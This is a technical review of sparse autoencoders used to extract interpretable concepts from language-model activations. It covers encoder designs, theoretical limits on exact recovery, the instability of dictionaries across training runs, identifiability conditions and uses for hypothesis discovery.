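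GPT-4 read text fragments on which a concept was active and wrote a short description of the concept. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the concept's activity on other fragments, and the concept's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the early layers, the autoencoder's concepts scored far higher on average than neurons, random directions, principal components or the directions found by ICA. This advantage shrank with depth, and by layer 4 the scores were similar to those of ICA. In the last layer there was little improvement. Many individual scores were also modest. The first five concepts in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

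The causal test used sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with the name of the other person mentioned. Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on a variant with a different name, recorded the concept values, and copied some of them into the run on the original sentence. They could bring the output close to that of the variant with fewer and smaller changes using the dictionary than using principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. The dictionaries also lost information. Replacing the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with their reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40.

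Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a simpler network and far more data. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They looked most closely at a dictionary with 4,096 atoms, one of which responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (word fragments), but 81% of the tokens on which this atom is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the atom to zero made the network worse at predicting Arabic tokens. The neuron most closely correlated with the atom responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

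Bricken and colleagues chose such examples because they were easy to check, so they also measured how much of the layer the whole dictionary captured. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, the network kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. The largest dictionary kept 94.5%. As a control, they shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a dictionary on the shuffled network's activations. Many of the resulting concepts each responded to a single token, and they could make little sense of the rest. The richer concepts of the trained network were therefore not just patterns in the text.

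Both papers give early hints that there may be no single correct dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off with reconstruction error, without a bend that would mark a natural number of active concepts. Bricken and colleagues found that a dictionary of 512 atoms had one concept for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three and a dictionary of 16,384 had more. They conjectured that an ideal set of concepts exists and that small dictionaries summarise it.

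In 2024 researchers applied sparse autoencoders to commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied them to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A third-party summary, *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, gives the dictionary sizes as 1, 4 and 34 million concepts, all for the residual stream in the middle of the model. Templeton and colleagues first examined hand-picked concepts, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and then used automated methods to check whether most of the others were interpretable. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million concepts on GPT-4. According to O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues also found regular scaling laws for the autoencoder's size and sparsity.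 These results show that the method scales, but they can't show how accurately the encoder infers the concepts, because nobody knows the true codes behind a language model's activations.

### One linear layer and a nonlinearity

A sparse autoencoder computes a code c and a reconstruction ẑ from an activation z:

c = σ(W(z − b) + a),

ẑ = Dc + b.

W is the encoder's matrix, D is the dictionary, and a and b are lists of offsets. The function σ makes the code sparse. In the 2023 work it was the ReLU, and training minimised

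‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ |cᵢ|.

This is the loss used in sparse coding, but an autoencoder can only use codes that its encoder produces. Because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, the corresponding prior is the positive half of the Laplace distribution. Later work derives losses of this kind from the ELBO.

As in sparse coding, both groups fixed the length of the atoms, and the L1 term shrinks the coefficient of every active concept. A new problem is that some units stop responding to any input during training. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these dead units to match activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

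The encoder of a sparse autoencoder is simpler than LISTA, which repeats its update several times, but it has a harder task. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that LISTA takes the dictionary as given, while a sparse autoencoder learns the dictionary and encoder together. Training may therefore settle on a dictionary and encoder that reconstruct the training data well without finding the right sparse code.

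Two later choices of σ avoid the shrinkage. TopK keeps the k largest entries of W(z − b) + a and sets the others to zero, so k fixes the sparsity and the loss needs no L1 penalty. JumpReLU leaves an entry unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. Its loss penalises the number of active concepts instead of the sum of their activations. That number changes in jumps as a threshold moves, so training needs an approximate gradient.

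JumpReLU lets the number of active concepts vary from token to token. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose it for their dictionaries of the Qwen3 models because earlier work had found that it gave a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than TopK. The linear part of their encoder is the same as in the 2023 sparse autoencoders.

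The three-atom example shows how the functions differ. Suppose the encoder takes the inner product of the observation with each atom (W = Dᵀ and b = 0), and the observation is "cherry" at strength 0.5, 1 or 2. The correct code has that strength in the third entry and zeros elsewhere.

| Nonlinearity | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no offset | (0.35, 0.35, 0.5) | (0.71, 0.71, 1) | (1.41, 1.41, 2) |
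| ReLU, offset −0.8 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.2) | (0.61, 0.61, 1.2) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.8 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1.41, 1.41, 2) |
| TopK, k = 1 | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |

With a fixed offset or threshold, the encoder misses weak cherries, and strong ones also activate "red" and "round". At strength 1, JumpReLU returns the right value, while the ReLU with an offset shrinks it to 0.2.

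### Why a ReLU encoder cannot be exact

Encoder weights other than Dᵀ might do better. Suppose that every observation contains exactly one concept, at any positive strength. Then ReLU(z₁ − z₂) equals the strength of "red" when "red" is present and is zero for "round" and "cherry". ReLU(z₂ − z₁) does the same for "round". The best direction for detecting "red" is therefore (1, −1), although its atom is (1, 0). Cunningham and colleagues ruled out this solution by tying the encoder to the dictionary, which forces the model to use the same direction to detect a concept and to reconstruct it.

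No such unit exists for "cherry". A linear-ReLU unit has the form ReLU(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + a). To be exact, it must meet these conditions:

1. It must return zero for every multiple of d1 = (1, 0), however large, so w₁ can't be positive.
2. It must return zero for every multiple of d2 = (0, 1), so w₂ can't be positive.
3. It must return zero for arbitrarily small multiples of d1, so a can't be positive either.

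Both coordinates of a cherry are positive, so w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + a is never above zero and the unit never responds. Because d3 is a positive combination of d1 and d2, a unit that ignores all multiples of those two atoms must also ignore d3. JumpReLU fails for the same reason, since the unit would have to stay below its threshold for all multiples of d1 and d2 but exceed it for strong cherries.

If only one atom is active, TopK with k = 1 and W = Dᵀ recovers the code exactly for any dictionary of distinct unit-length atoms. The inner product of the input s·dᵢ with dᵢ is s, and with any other atom it is smaller, so the largest entry gives the right concept and the right value. TopK compares the units with each other, whereas ReLU computes each unit's output separately. This comparison is a simple form of the competition that LISTA learns.

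The ReLU's failure also depends on concepts varying in strength. If every concept always has strength 1, the unit ReLU(2.41(z₁ + z₂ − 1)) returns 1 for "cherry" and zero for the other two. The failure depends on the arrangement of the atoms too. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, a small network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. None of these directions is a positive combination of the others, so a ReLU encoder can recover a single active feature exactly. In their pentagon, each direction is a positive combination of its two neighbours, so exact recovery is impossible.

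O'Neill and colleagues proved that once two concepts can be active together, no arrangement of the atoms lets an encoder made of a linear map and a simple nonlinearity recover every code. The theorem assumes N concepts, of which at most K are active, with K at least 2, and a dictionary that maps the codes into M dimensions. M is less than N but large enough to guarantee that a suitable solver can find the codes. This guarantee comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse codes from few measurements. O'Neill and colleagues call the encoder's shortfall an amortisation gap and measure it against the true code, whereas Cremer and colleagues had measured the gap in VAEs as a loss of ELBO.

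The proof omits the offsets and uses the matrix A = WD, whose entry Aᵢⱼ is the input that unit i receives from concept j when concept j has strength 1.

1. When concept j is active alone, its own unit must return its strength, so Aⱼⱼ = 1. Every other unit must return zero, so Aᵢⱼ is zero or negative.
2. When concepts i and j are both active, unit i receives cᵢ + Aᵢⱼcⱼ, because the encoder is linear up to this point. It must still return cᵢ, so Aᵢⱼ = 0.
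3. Applying this to every pair makes A the identity matrix, which has rank N. But A maps codes through a space of only M dimensions, so its rank is at most M, which is less than N.

O'Neill and colleagues state that the result extends to encoders with offsets. They left measuring the gap in TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders to future work, but the rank argument also covers these encoders when any two concepts can occur together and vary independently in strength. TopK and JumpReLU leave the values of active concepts unchanged, so step 2 still applies. TopK solves the problem of choosing one concept among many, but it cannot remove the interference between two concepts that are active at once.

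The theorem rules out perfect recovery but does not give the size of the error, which may be modest when the atoms are nearly orthogonal. Suppose 100 concepts of strength 1 are active in 4,096 dimensions, the atoms point in random directions, and W = Dᵀ. The interference at each unit then has a standard deviation of about √(100/4096), or 0.16. A threshold could still separate most active concepts from inactive ones, but the estimated strengths of the active concepts would be noisy. Learned dictionaries often contain clusters of similar atoms, for which the interference is much larger.

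Rangamani and colleagues in 2018 and Nguyen and colleagues in 2019, among others, had proved that one-layer autoencoders can recover sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues explain that these results are compatible with their own theorem, which requires exact recovery of every possible sparse code. The earlier results assume that training starts close to the true dictionary and that the codes come from a particular random distribution, and they guarantee only approximate recovery or success with high probability.

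### Measuring the gap

If a single linear layer is the problem, one can keep the autoencoder's learned dictionary, discard the encoder and run a solver such as ISTA or matching pursuit for each activation. O'Neill and colleagues credit this method, called inference-time optimisation, to a 2024 report by Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Cremer and colleagues had measured the amortisation gap of a VAE in a similar way.

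O'Neill and colleagues compared this method with three others on artificial data, where the true codes are known. One was an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Another used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with at least one hidden layer, as its encoder. The third was sparse coding, which uses a solver both during and after training. In the main experiments, three of 16 concepts were active in each eight-dimensional observation. Almost every dictionary of this size has a spark of 9, so three-atom codes are unique.

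They scored each method by the mean correlation coefficient, which matches every true concept to a learned one and averages the absolute correlations between them. A perfect method scores 1. They varied what the methods received across three experiments.

| Given to the methods | Compared | Recovery of the codes |
|---|---|---|
| True codes | SAE, MLP | Widest MLP about 0.1 above the SAE |
| True dictionary | SAE, MLP, SAE with solver | MLPs nearly 10% above the SAE, solver best |
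| Neither | All four | Sparse coding over 10% above the rest, which were similar |

The first experiment isolates the encoder best. Both networks trained directly on the right answers, so the difference in their scores reflects what each can represent or learn. The gap was slightly larger in a bigger test with 1,000 concepts, 200 dimensions, 20 active concepts and 500,000 observations. The paper describes the concept values as draws from a standard normal distribution, which would make half of them negative. A ReLU can't return negative values, so this may have lowered both networks' scores, but it doesn't explain why the MLP did better.

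In the second experiment, a wide MLP learned faster than a narrow one but reached a similar final performance. The solver, which started from the autoencoder's codes, did best. This comparison is less controlled because, as O'Neill and colleagues write the objectives, the encoders were trained to minimise only reconstruction error, while the solver's objective also included an L1 penalty. Part of the solver's advantage may therefore have come from the penalty.

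In the third experiment, which is closest to practice, inference-time optimisation brought no clear benefit. The solver had to use the autoencoder's dictionary, whose atoms matched the true ones about 10% less well than those learned with an MLP encoder or by sparse coding. A weak encoder can thus distort the dictionary during training, and even an accurate solver can't find the right code afterwards if the atoms point in the wrong directions. The experiment was small, however, with only 1,024 training observations.

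Sparse coding also beat the autoencoder across nearly all combinations of N, M and K that O'Neill and colleagues tried. Its lead was larger where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible, as expected if the encoder were causing the gap. The MLP was only slightly better than the autoencoder in these tests, and only when there were more dimensions. In the tests where neither the codes nor the dictionary was given, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6 when some concepts were much more common than others, as in natural language. Sparse coding remained the best method, but by a smaller margin.

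Their version of sparse coding was basic, and a standard implementation of dictionary learning clearly outperformed it, so the experiments may understate what a good solver can do. The experiments also omitted the newer autoencoders, so they do not show how much of the gap TopK or JumpReLU would have closed.

### The case for a weak encoder

Bricken and colleagues knew about stronger solvers and had tried several classical ones. One of the two reasons they gave for choosing a sparse autoencoder was that they wanted to train on billions of activations. O'Neill and colleagues counted arithmetic operations and found that one step of their own solver takes about as many as a full pass through a sparse autoencoder, so inference with 100 steps takes about 100 times as many.

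The second reason would apply even with unlimited compute. Bricken and colleagues worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover concepts from the activations that the network itself cannot access. The network can't be finding the sparsest code exactly, because that problem is computationally intractable in general. By contrast, they expected a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transformer's own MLP layers, to be about as good as those layers at extracting concepts from superposition.

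In the three-atom example, suppose the next layer has a neuron that detects "red" by taking the inner product with d1. An activation that contains only a cherry of strength 1 gives this neuron an input of 0.71. A perfect solver would correctly find no "red" among the causes of the activation, but the network will behave as if something red were present. An encoder that makes the same mistake as the network may predict this behaviour better. The best extractor therefore depends on whether a researcher wants to know what produced an activation or what information later layers take from it.

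O'Neill and colleagues consider it excessive to restrict the encoder to one linear layer, since a transformer's activations result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. This answers only part of the objection, because complicated processing before a layer does not guarantee that later layers can recover every concept. But a deep network has many layers after the one under study, which together can carry out several steps of inference. The argument for a weak encoder is therefore strongest for Bricken and colleagues' own one-layer transformer, where the remaining path to the output is approximately linear.

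O'Neill and colleagues also tested the concern that stronger encoders might find unnatural concepts that people cannot interpret. They trained three methods on activations from the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small, covering 406 million tokens: an ordinary sparse autoencoder, an autoencoder with an MLP encoder, and sparse coding with a solver that took 100 steps per batch. Each method learned a dictionary of 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions.

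GPT-4o described 500 concepts from each method, using the ten tokens that activated each concept most and the concept's direct effect on the model's predictions. A second instance of GPT-4o then used each description to judge which new examples would activate the concept. The F1 score combines the precision of these judgements with their recall, the share of activating examples correctly identified, and is 1 if every judgement is correct.

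| Method | Normalised squared error | Active concepts per token | Dead concepts | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | About 0.6 |

The count for sparse coding ignores values below 0.00001, because its solver never returned exact zeros.

The MLP encoder gave better reconstructions with fewer active concepts, and its concepts were easier to describe. This is evidence that an encoder need not be simple for its concepts to be interpretable. The lower scores are less informative than they seem, because if half of the test examples were active, always answering "active" would give an F1 of 0.67, which is above the median for both the sparse autoencoder and sparse coding. The solver, the strongest inference method compared, did not improve the score. O'Neill and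 colleagues attribute this to poor tuning and say that the MLP's advantage over the sparse autoencoder also needs explanation.

None of these scores settles Bricken and colleagues' second objection, because a concept can have a clear description and still play no part in the network's later computation. Testing the objection would require changing the concepts that only the stronger encoder finds and measuring the effect on the network's output, as they did for the Arabic-script concept.

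## Different concepts from the same data, 2025

A concept can have a clear description and still be the result of chance in one training run. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that small dictionaries summarise an ideal set of concepts. If so, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find much the same concepts, and a larger autoencoder should refine the concepts a smaller one has found. Two groups tested these expectations in early 2025, and neither expectation held up well.

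### Changing only the random start

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. Each autoencoder learned 32,768 concepts from the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model.

An autoencoder's concepts come in no particular order, so comparing two autoencoders requires pairing up their concepts first. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (the inner product of two directions after scaling both to length one). They ran it once on the atoms and once on the encoder's directions. They counted a concept as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

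By this rule, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their concepts. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two dictionaries of about 131,000 concepts shared only 30%. Most pairs were either close matches or clear mismatches, and Paulo and Belrose called the mismatched concepts orphans. Adding seven more runs on Pythia reduced the share of orphans only slowly, and about 35% of the concepts in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some concepts would stay unmatched however many runs were added.

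Some orphans were interpretable. A language model described every concept, and Paulo and Belrose tested each description on 100 passages that activated the concept and 100 that did not. Shared concepts scored higher on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its similarity to its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its high score, so it shows that a single run can miss an interpretable concept, but not how often.

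They attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima. Overlap rose with longer training, so some of the disagreement probably came from runs that had not finished improving. Overlap fell when they enlarged the dictionary or allowed more concepts to be active at once.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of concepts, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They compared eight autoencoders trained on the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 concepts, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 concepts.

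To test completeness, they moved concepts from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. Each moved concept keeps its encoder unit and atom, and adds its contribution to the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction. If the reconstruction error falls, the concept carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented the concept's information, which the reconstruction now counts twice.

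On GPT-2, adding a concept to the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error when the concept's atom had a similarity below 0.7 to every atom already there. Leask and colleagues used this threshold to sort the concepts, since testing every combination was impractical. Of the 1,536 concepts in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, and adding them reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and its atom had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the nearest atoms in the smaller dictionary.

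Missing concepts are compatible with Bricken and colleagues' conjecture, because a small summary has to leave some out. The conjecture is harder to reconcile with the other finding, that some concepts in the larger dictionaries resembled several concepts in the smaller ones, as if training had fused them.

Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Suppose every input shows one of three shapes in one of three colours. A dictionary of six atoms, one for each shape and each colour, reconstructs every input with two active concepts. A dictionary of nine atoms, one for each combination, needs only one. Both reconstruct the data perfectly, but the nine-atom dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty, even if colour and shape are independent. The three-atom example has the same structure, since "cherry" points halfway between "red" and "round". With enough spare atoms, training may add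 "cherry" only because it makes the code shorter.

To look for such fusions in a real dictionary, they trained a second autoencoder on the atoms of the first. This "meta-SAE" described 49,152 atoms using 2,304 more basic directions, with about four per atom. It broke the atom for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. As a check, they gave a language model the descriptions of an atom's parts and asked it to pick the right atom from five candidates. It picked correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

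The basic directions also resembled the atoms of a smaller autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which supports the idea that large dictionaries combine the concepts of small ones. But the decomposition explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms, so Einstein's atom may contain something specific to Einstein that the basic directions do not capture.

Dictionary size therefore matters to engineers. Suppressing "scientist" in a small dictionary will affect text about Einstein, but in a large dictionary Einstein has a separate atom, which suppressing "scientist" may not affect. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

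### An average similarity of 0.82

Later in 2025, Song, Muhamed and colleagues disputed the conclusion that instability is unavoidable in *Position*. They argued that researchers should routinely measure whether repeated runs agree, and that a suitable design makes agreement high. They also paired atoms with the Hungarian algorithm, but reported the average absolute similarity of the pairs instead of the share of pairs above a threshold.

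The autoencoders had 16,384 concepts for Pythia-160M and 65,536 for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK, one of the designs compared, fixes the average number of active concepts per input over a batch instead of the exact number for each input. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a concept is active and how strong it is.

| Design | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
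| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

An average of 0.82 and a share of 42% are closer than they look, because the average would still be about 0.82 if 39% of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest all fell just short of 0.7. But the difference in measurement doesn't explain everything. In one comparison of two TopK runs, 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, which, combined with the average, means that at least half of the pairs must have reached 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's rule also requires the encoder's directions to agree, which Song and colleagues did not require.

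The autoencoders also differed. Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each design and kept the one with the most consistent dictionaries. For TopK on Pythia this was k = 20, the lowest value they tried. They also used half as many concepts as Paulo and Belrose and took activations from the residual stream instead of an MLP layer. Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries and fewer active concepts increase agreement, so the smaller dictionary and low k should have raised the score. Song and colleagues trained on only 500 million tokens, a sixteenth as many as Paulo and Belrose, which should have lowered it.

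Leask and colleagues had reported an even higher figure for GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, where 94% of the concepts in one had a counterpart in the other with a similarity above 0.7. This test lets several concepts share one counterpart and ignores the encoder. Paulo and Belrose found that many-to-one matching made little difference on their own dictionaries, so the matching rule is unlikely to explain the gap. They suggest that smaller dictionaries and the use of ReLU explain it instead.

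Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK, even at equal sparsity, but Song and colleagues found them the least stable design on both models. Song and colleagues cite the 30% figure as a result about standard autoencoders, but Paulo and Belrose do not describe it that way. The findings may differ because many concepts in Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries were almost never active, which lowered the average stability, or because their ReLU autoencoder included the length of its atoms in the penalty instead of fixing it. Without an experiment that changes one of these factors at a time, it remains unclear which design is more stable.

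The studies broadly agree that common concepts are more reproducible than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries for Pythia, the average similarity was 0.51 for the 127 least active concepts and 0.96 for the 33 most active. Similar atoms also had similar meanings. When a language model rated how similar the descriptions of paired concepts were on a scale from 1 to 10, pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. A high overall average can hide poor agreement about rare concepts, which may be the ones an investigator most wants to find.

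### What agreement says about correctness

Song and colleagues used artificial data to check whether agreement between runs means that the autoencoders have recovered the true atoms. In the simplest test, three of 16 concepts were active in each eight-dimensional observation, and the autoencoders also had 16 atoms. TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true one, against 0.63 for ReLU. The ReLU score is close to chance, because two random dictionaries of this size would score roughly 0.6 after optimal matching. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia's activations, random dictionaries would score below 0.2, so the scores in the table are well above chance.

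Agreement between runs fell when the number of atoms in the dictionary differed from the number of true concepts. With 160 atoms for 80 true concepts, TopK runs matched the true concepts at 0.95 but each other at only 0.77. Each dictionary contained good copies of the true atoms, plus spare atoms that differed from run to run. With 80 atoms for 800 true concepts, the match to the true concepts fell to 0.75 and the match between runs to 0.60. Low agreement can mean that a dictionary is too large or too small, and nobody knows the true number of concepts in a language model.

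High agreement between runs doesn't show that the concepts are correct, since different runs can produce the same wrong concepts. Nelson and colleagues prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the codes undetermined.

### The shape that an encoder assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, work out what each type of encoder assumes about the concepts. Their starting point is that most of the usual nonlinearities are projections. The encoder first computes a list of numbers v with a linear map, and then returns the point nearest to v in some allowed set S:

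Π(v) = the p in S that minimises ‖p − v‖².

For a ReLU, S contains all lists without negative entries, and for TopK, only those with at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a second projection that switches each concept fully on or off.

For v = (0.9, −0.3, 0.4), a ReLU returns (0.9, 0, 0.4), and TopK with k = 1 returns (0.9, 0, 0). If S instead contains all nonnegative lists that add up to one, the nearest point is (0.75, 0, 0.25). All three encoders give the first concept the largest value, but only TopK marks the third as absent.

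Training the autoencoder is then sparse coding with this projection as an extra constraint. The constraint fixes the shape of the region in which each concept can be active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a single unit can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from all the others. TopK compares units with each other, so its regions can have more complicated shapes, but they depend mainly on direction. It also gives every input the same number of active concepts, which suits data where every concept needs the same number of dimensions.

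In one experiment, Hindupur and colleagues represented each concept as a cluster of points in the plane. A straight line could separate each cluster far from the origin from the rest, but not the clusters closer in. They trained autoencoders at many sparsity levels and measured how well the best single unit identified each cluster, using the F1 score, which is 1 if a unit responds to every point in the cluster and to no others.

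ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 score of 1 on a separable cluster, but neither exceeded 0.5 at any sparsity level on one that was not separable. Each unit responds to a half-space, so a unit that responds to a cluster near the origin also responds to whatever lies further out in the same direction. If it responds to three equally large clusters but should detect only one, it finds every point of that cluster, but only a third of its responses are correct, so its F1 score is 0.5. More training data would not help, because the region is a half-space whatever the unit's weights are.

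TopK instead struggled when concepts differed in dimension. With clusters that filled subspaces of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. A value of k that suited the simplest concept was too small for the others, while a value large enough for the most complex one spread simple concepts over many units.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, which measures the distance from the input to a set of learned reference points and projects the result onto lists of numbers that add up to one. Its best units scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, it also had the best detectors for the ten object classes they tested. But these tests favour SpaDE's assumption that distance separates the concepts. The concepts they tested were also all mutually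 exclusive, whereas superposition concerns concepts that can occur together.

*Projecting Assumptions* compares its argument to the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because in both, success depends on assumptions that match the data. The assumptions also affect what counts as a concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes concepts as directions from concepts as points. An ordinary sparse autoencoder adds directions in any positive amounts, so its reconstructions fill an unbounded cone. If the amounts must also sum to one, each reconstruction is a weighted average of reference points and stays in the bounded region between them. The cone is the natural choice for a concept whose strength varies without limit. When a concept is a place on a curve, such as a day of the week on a circle, points along the curve may describe it better than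 any direction.

### Conditions for a unique answer

Several groups have tried to state assumptions under which the concepts would be unique. Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the consistency of TopK, based on a 2015 theorem by Hillar and Sommer. Suppose two dictionaries with m atoms both reproduce the data exactly, using at most k atoms per observation, and each decodes different k-sparse codes to different points. If the data contain a suitable set of codes, the dictionaries must then have the same atoms, up to order and scale.

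The theorem guarantees that a suitable set exists with

k × (m choose k)²

codes, where "m choose k" is the number of ways to pick k atoms out of m. For the test with three active concepts out of 16, this is 940,800, about 19 times the number of observations that Song and colleagues used. For k = 20 and 16,384 atoms, it is about 10¹³³. Fewer observations may be enough in practice, and the recovery of the true atoms in the small test suggests that they are, but the theorem does not promise it.

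Song and colleagues also argue that training a TopK autoencoder produces a dictionary that maps different codes to different points. Their proof assumes that decoding any k-sparse code and then encoding the result returns the original code. Under this assumption, two different codes cannot decode to the same point, because the encoder returns only one code for each point.

The proof is correct, but O'Neill and colleagues' rank argument implies that an ordinary TopK encoder cannot make the round trip if it has more atoms than dimensions and k is at least 2. The theorem therefore describes an ideal that a TopK autoencoder may approach, and it can't explain the observed 0.82.

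Cui and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, study when an autoencoder recovers the true concepts from activations in superposition. They require the true concepts to be extremely sparse, the autoencoder's own code to be sparse, and the dictionary to be large enough. The extreme sparsity requirement is the main limitation, because autoencoders for language models typically use dozens of concepts per token. For data that do not meet it, they propose weighting parts of the reconstruction error differently, which brings the objective closer to recovering the true concepts but does not make the recovered concepts unique.

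Another approach is to make the data sparser before extracting concepts. In *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (2025), Joshi and colleagues use pairs of inputs that differ in several unknown concepts, and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between their activations. If a linear decoder D maps concepts c to activations z, then z′ − z = D(c′ − c), so concepts that stay the same cancel out. If two sentences differ only in language and sentiment, the difference has two active concepts, however many each sentence has.

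Nobody has to label what changed, but someone has to find pairs that differ in only a few respects, and each concept must change separately from the others in some of those pairs. The guarantee covers only the concepts that change between the paired inputs, so a concept that never changes goes undetected. Song and colleagues point out that this work treats dictionaries without an inverse as unidentifiable, which excludes superposition among the changing concepts.

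Zheng and colleagues compare whole classes of observations in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025). If the classes differ enough in the concepts they involve, the concepts can be identified without assumptions about their distribution or the form of the decoder. If the classes are diverse enough for only some of the concepts, those can still be identified. The class labels play the same role as the auxiliary variable in the iVAE, so the method suits data that already come in categories, but activations from ordinary text usually have no such labels.

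*From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran et al., 2024) aims to recover only the concepts of interest, whereas earlier work on identifiability aimed to recover every hidden factor. It defines a concept as a linear function of the hidden factors and uses datasets collected under different conditions on the concepts of interest. The number of datasets required grows with the number of these concepts instead of the number of hidden factors, which makes the task far more realistic for someone who cares about ten properties of a model with thousands of hidden factors. But the method requires data that vary in the relevant ways, so it gives up one attraction of unsupervised extraction, which is finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

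### Using concepts that are not unique

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend this open-ended search. They distinguish between acting on a concept that the researcher can name in advance and discovering one that the researcher can't. Most of the disappointing results for sparse autoencoders concern known concepts. In one evaluation that they discuss, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and those that used an autoencoder's concepts did no better than those that used the original activations. In another, by Wu and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning both steered a model more effectively than changing a concept's value.

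Peng and colleagues consider the first result unsurprising, because a code computed from an activation can't contain more information than the activation. The autoencoder's advantage is that it supplies a list of candidate concepts. A researcher who wants to know why some news headlines attract more clicks can compute the concepts in each headline, find those that predict clicks, and read their descriptions. The concepts might be surprise, protest, or a question about how to do something. These are familiar ideas, but the researcher didn't know beforehand that they predicted clicks.

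This use doesn't need a unique dictionary, as long as the researcher tests the hypothesis separately. Once the concept is described in words, people or a language model can label new headlines with it, and the researcher can check whether it still predicts clicks. The result doesn't depend on which random seed produced the concept, so an orphan is as good a source of hypotheses as a shared concept. Several different dictionaries may be better than one because each will contain concepts the others missed.

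However, fresh data are essential. If a researcher tested 16,384 irrelevant concepts at the usual 5% significance level, about 800 would appear to predict clicks by chance, and every additional dictionary would add more. Agreement between runs would not remove this problem, because a coincidence in the shared headlines could produce the same false result in every run.

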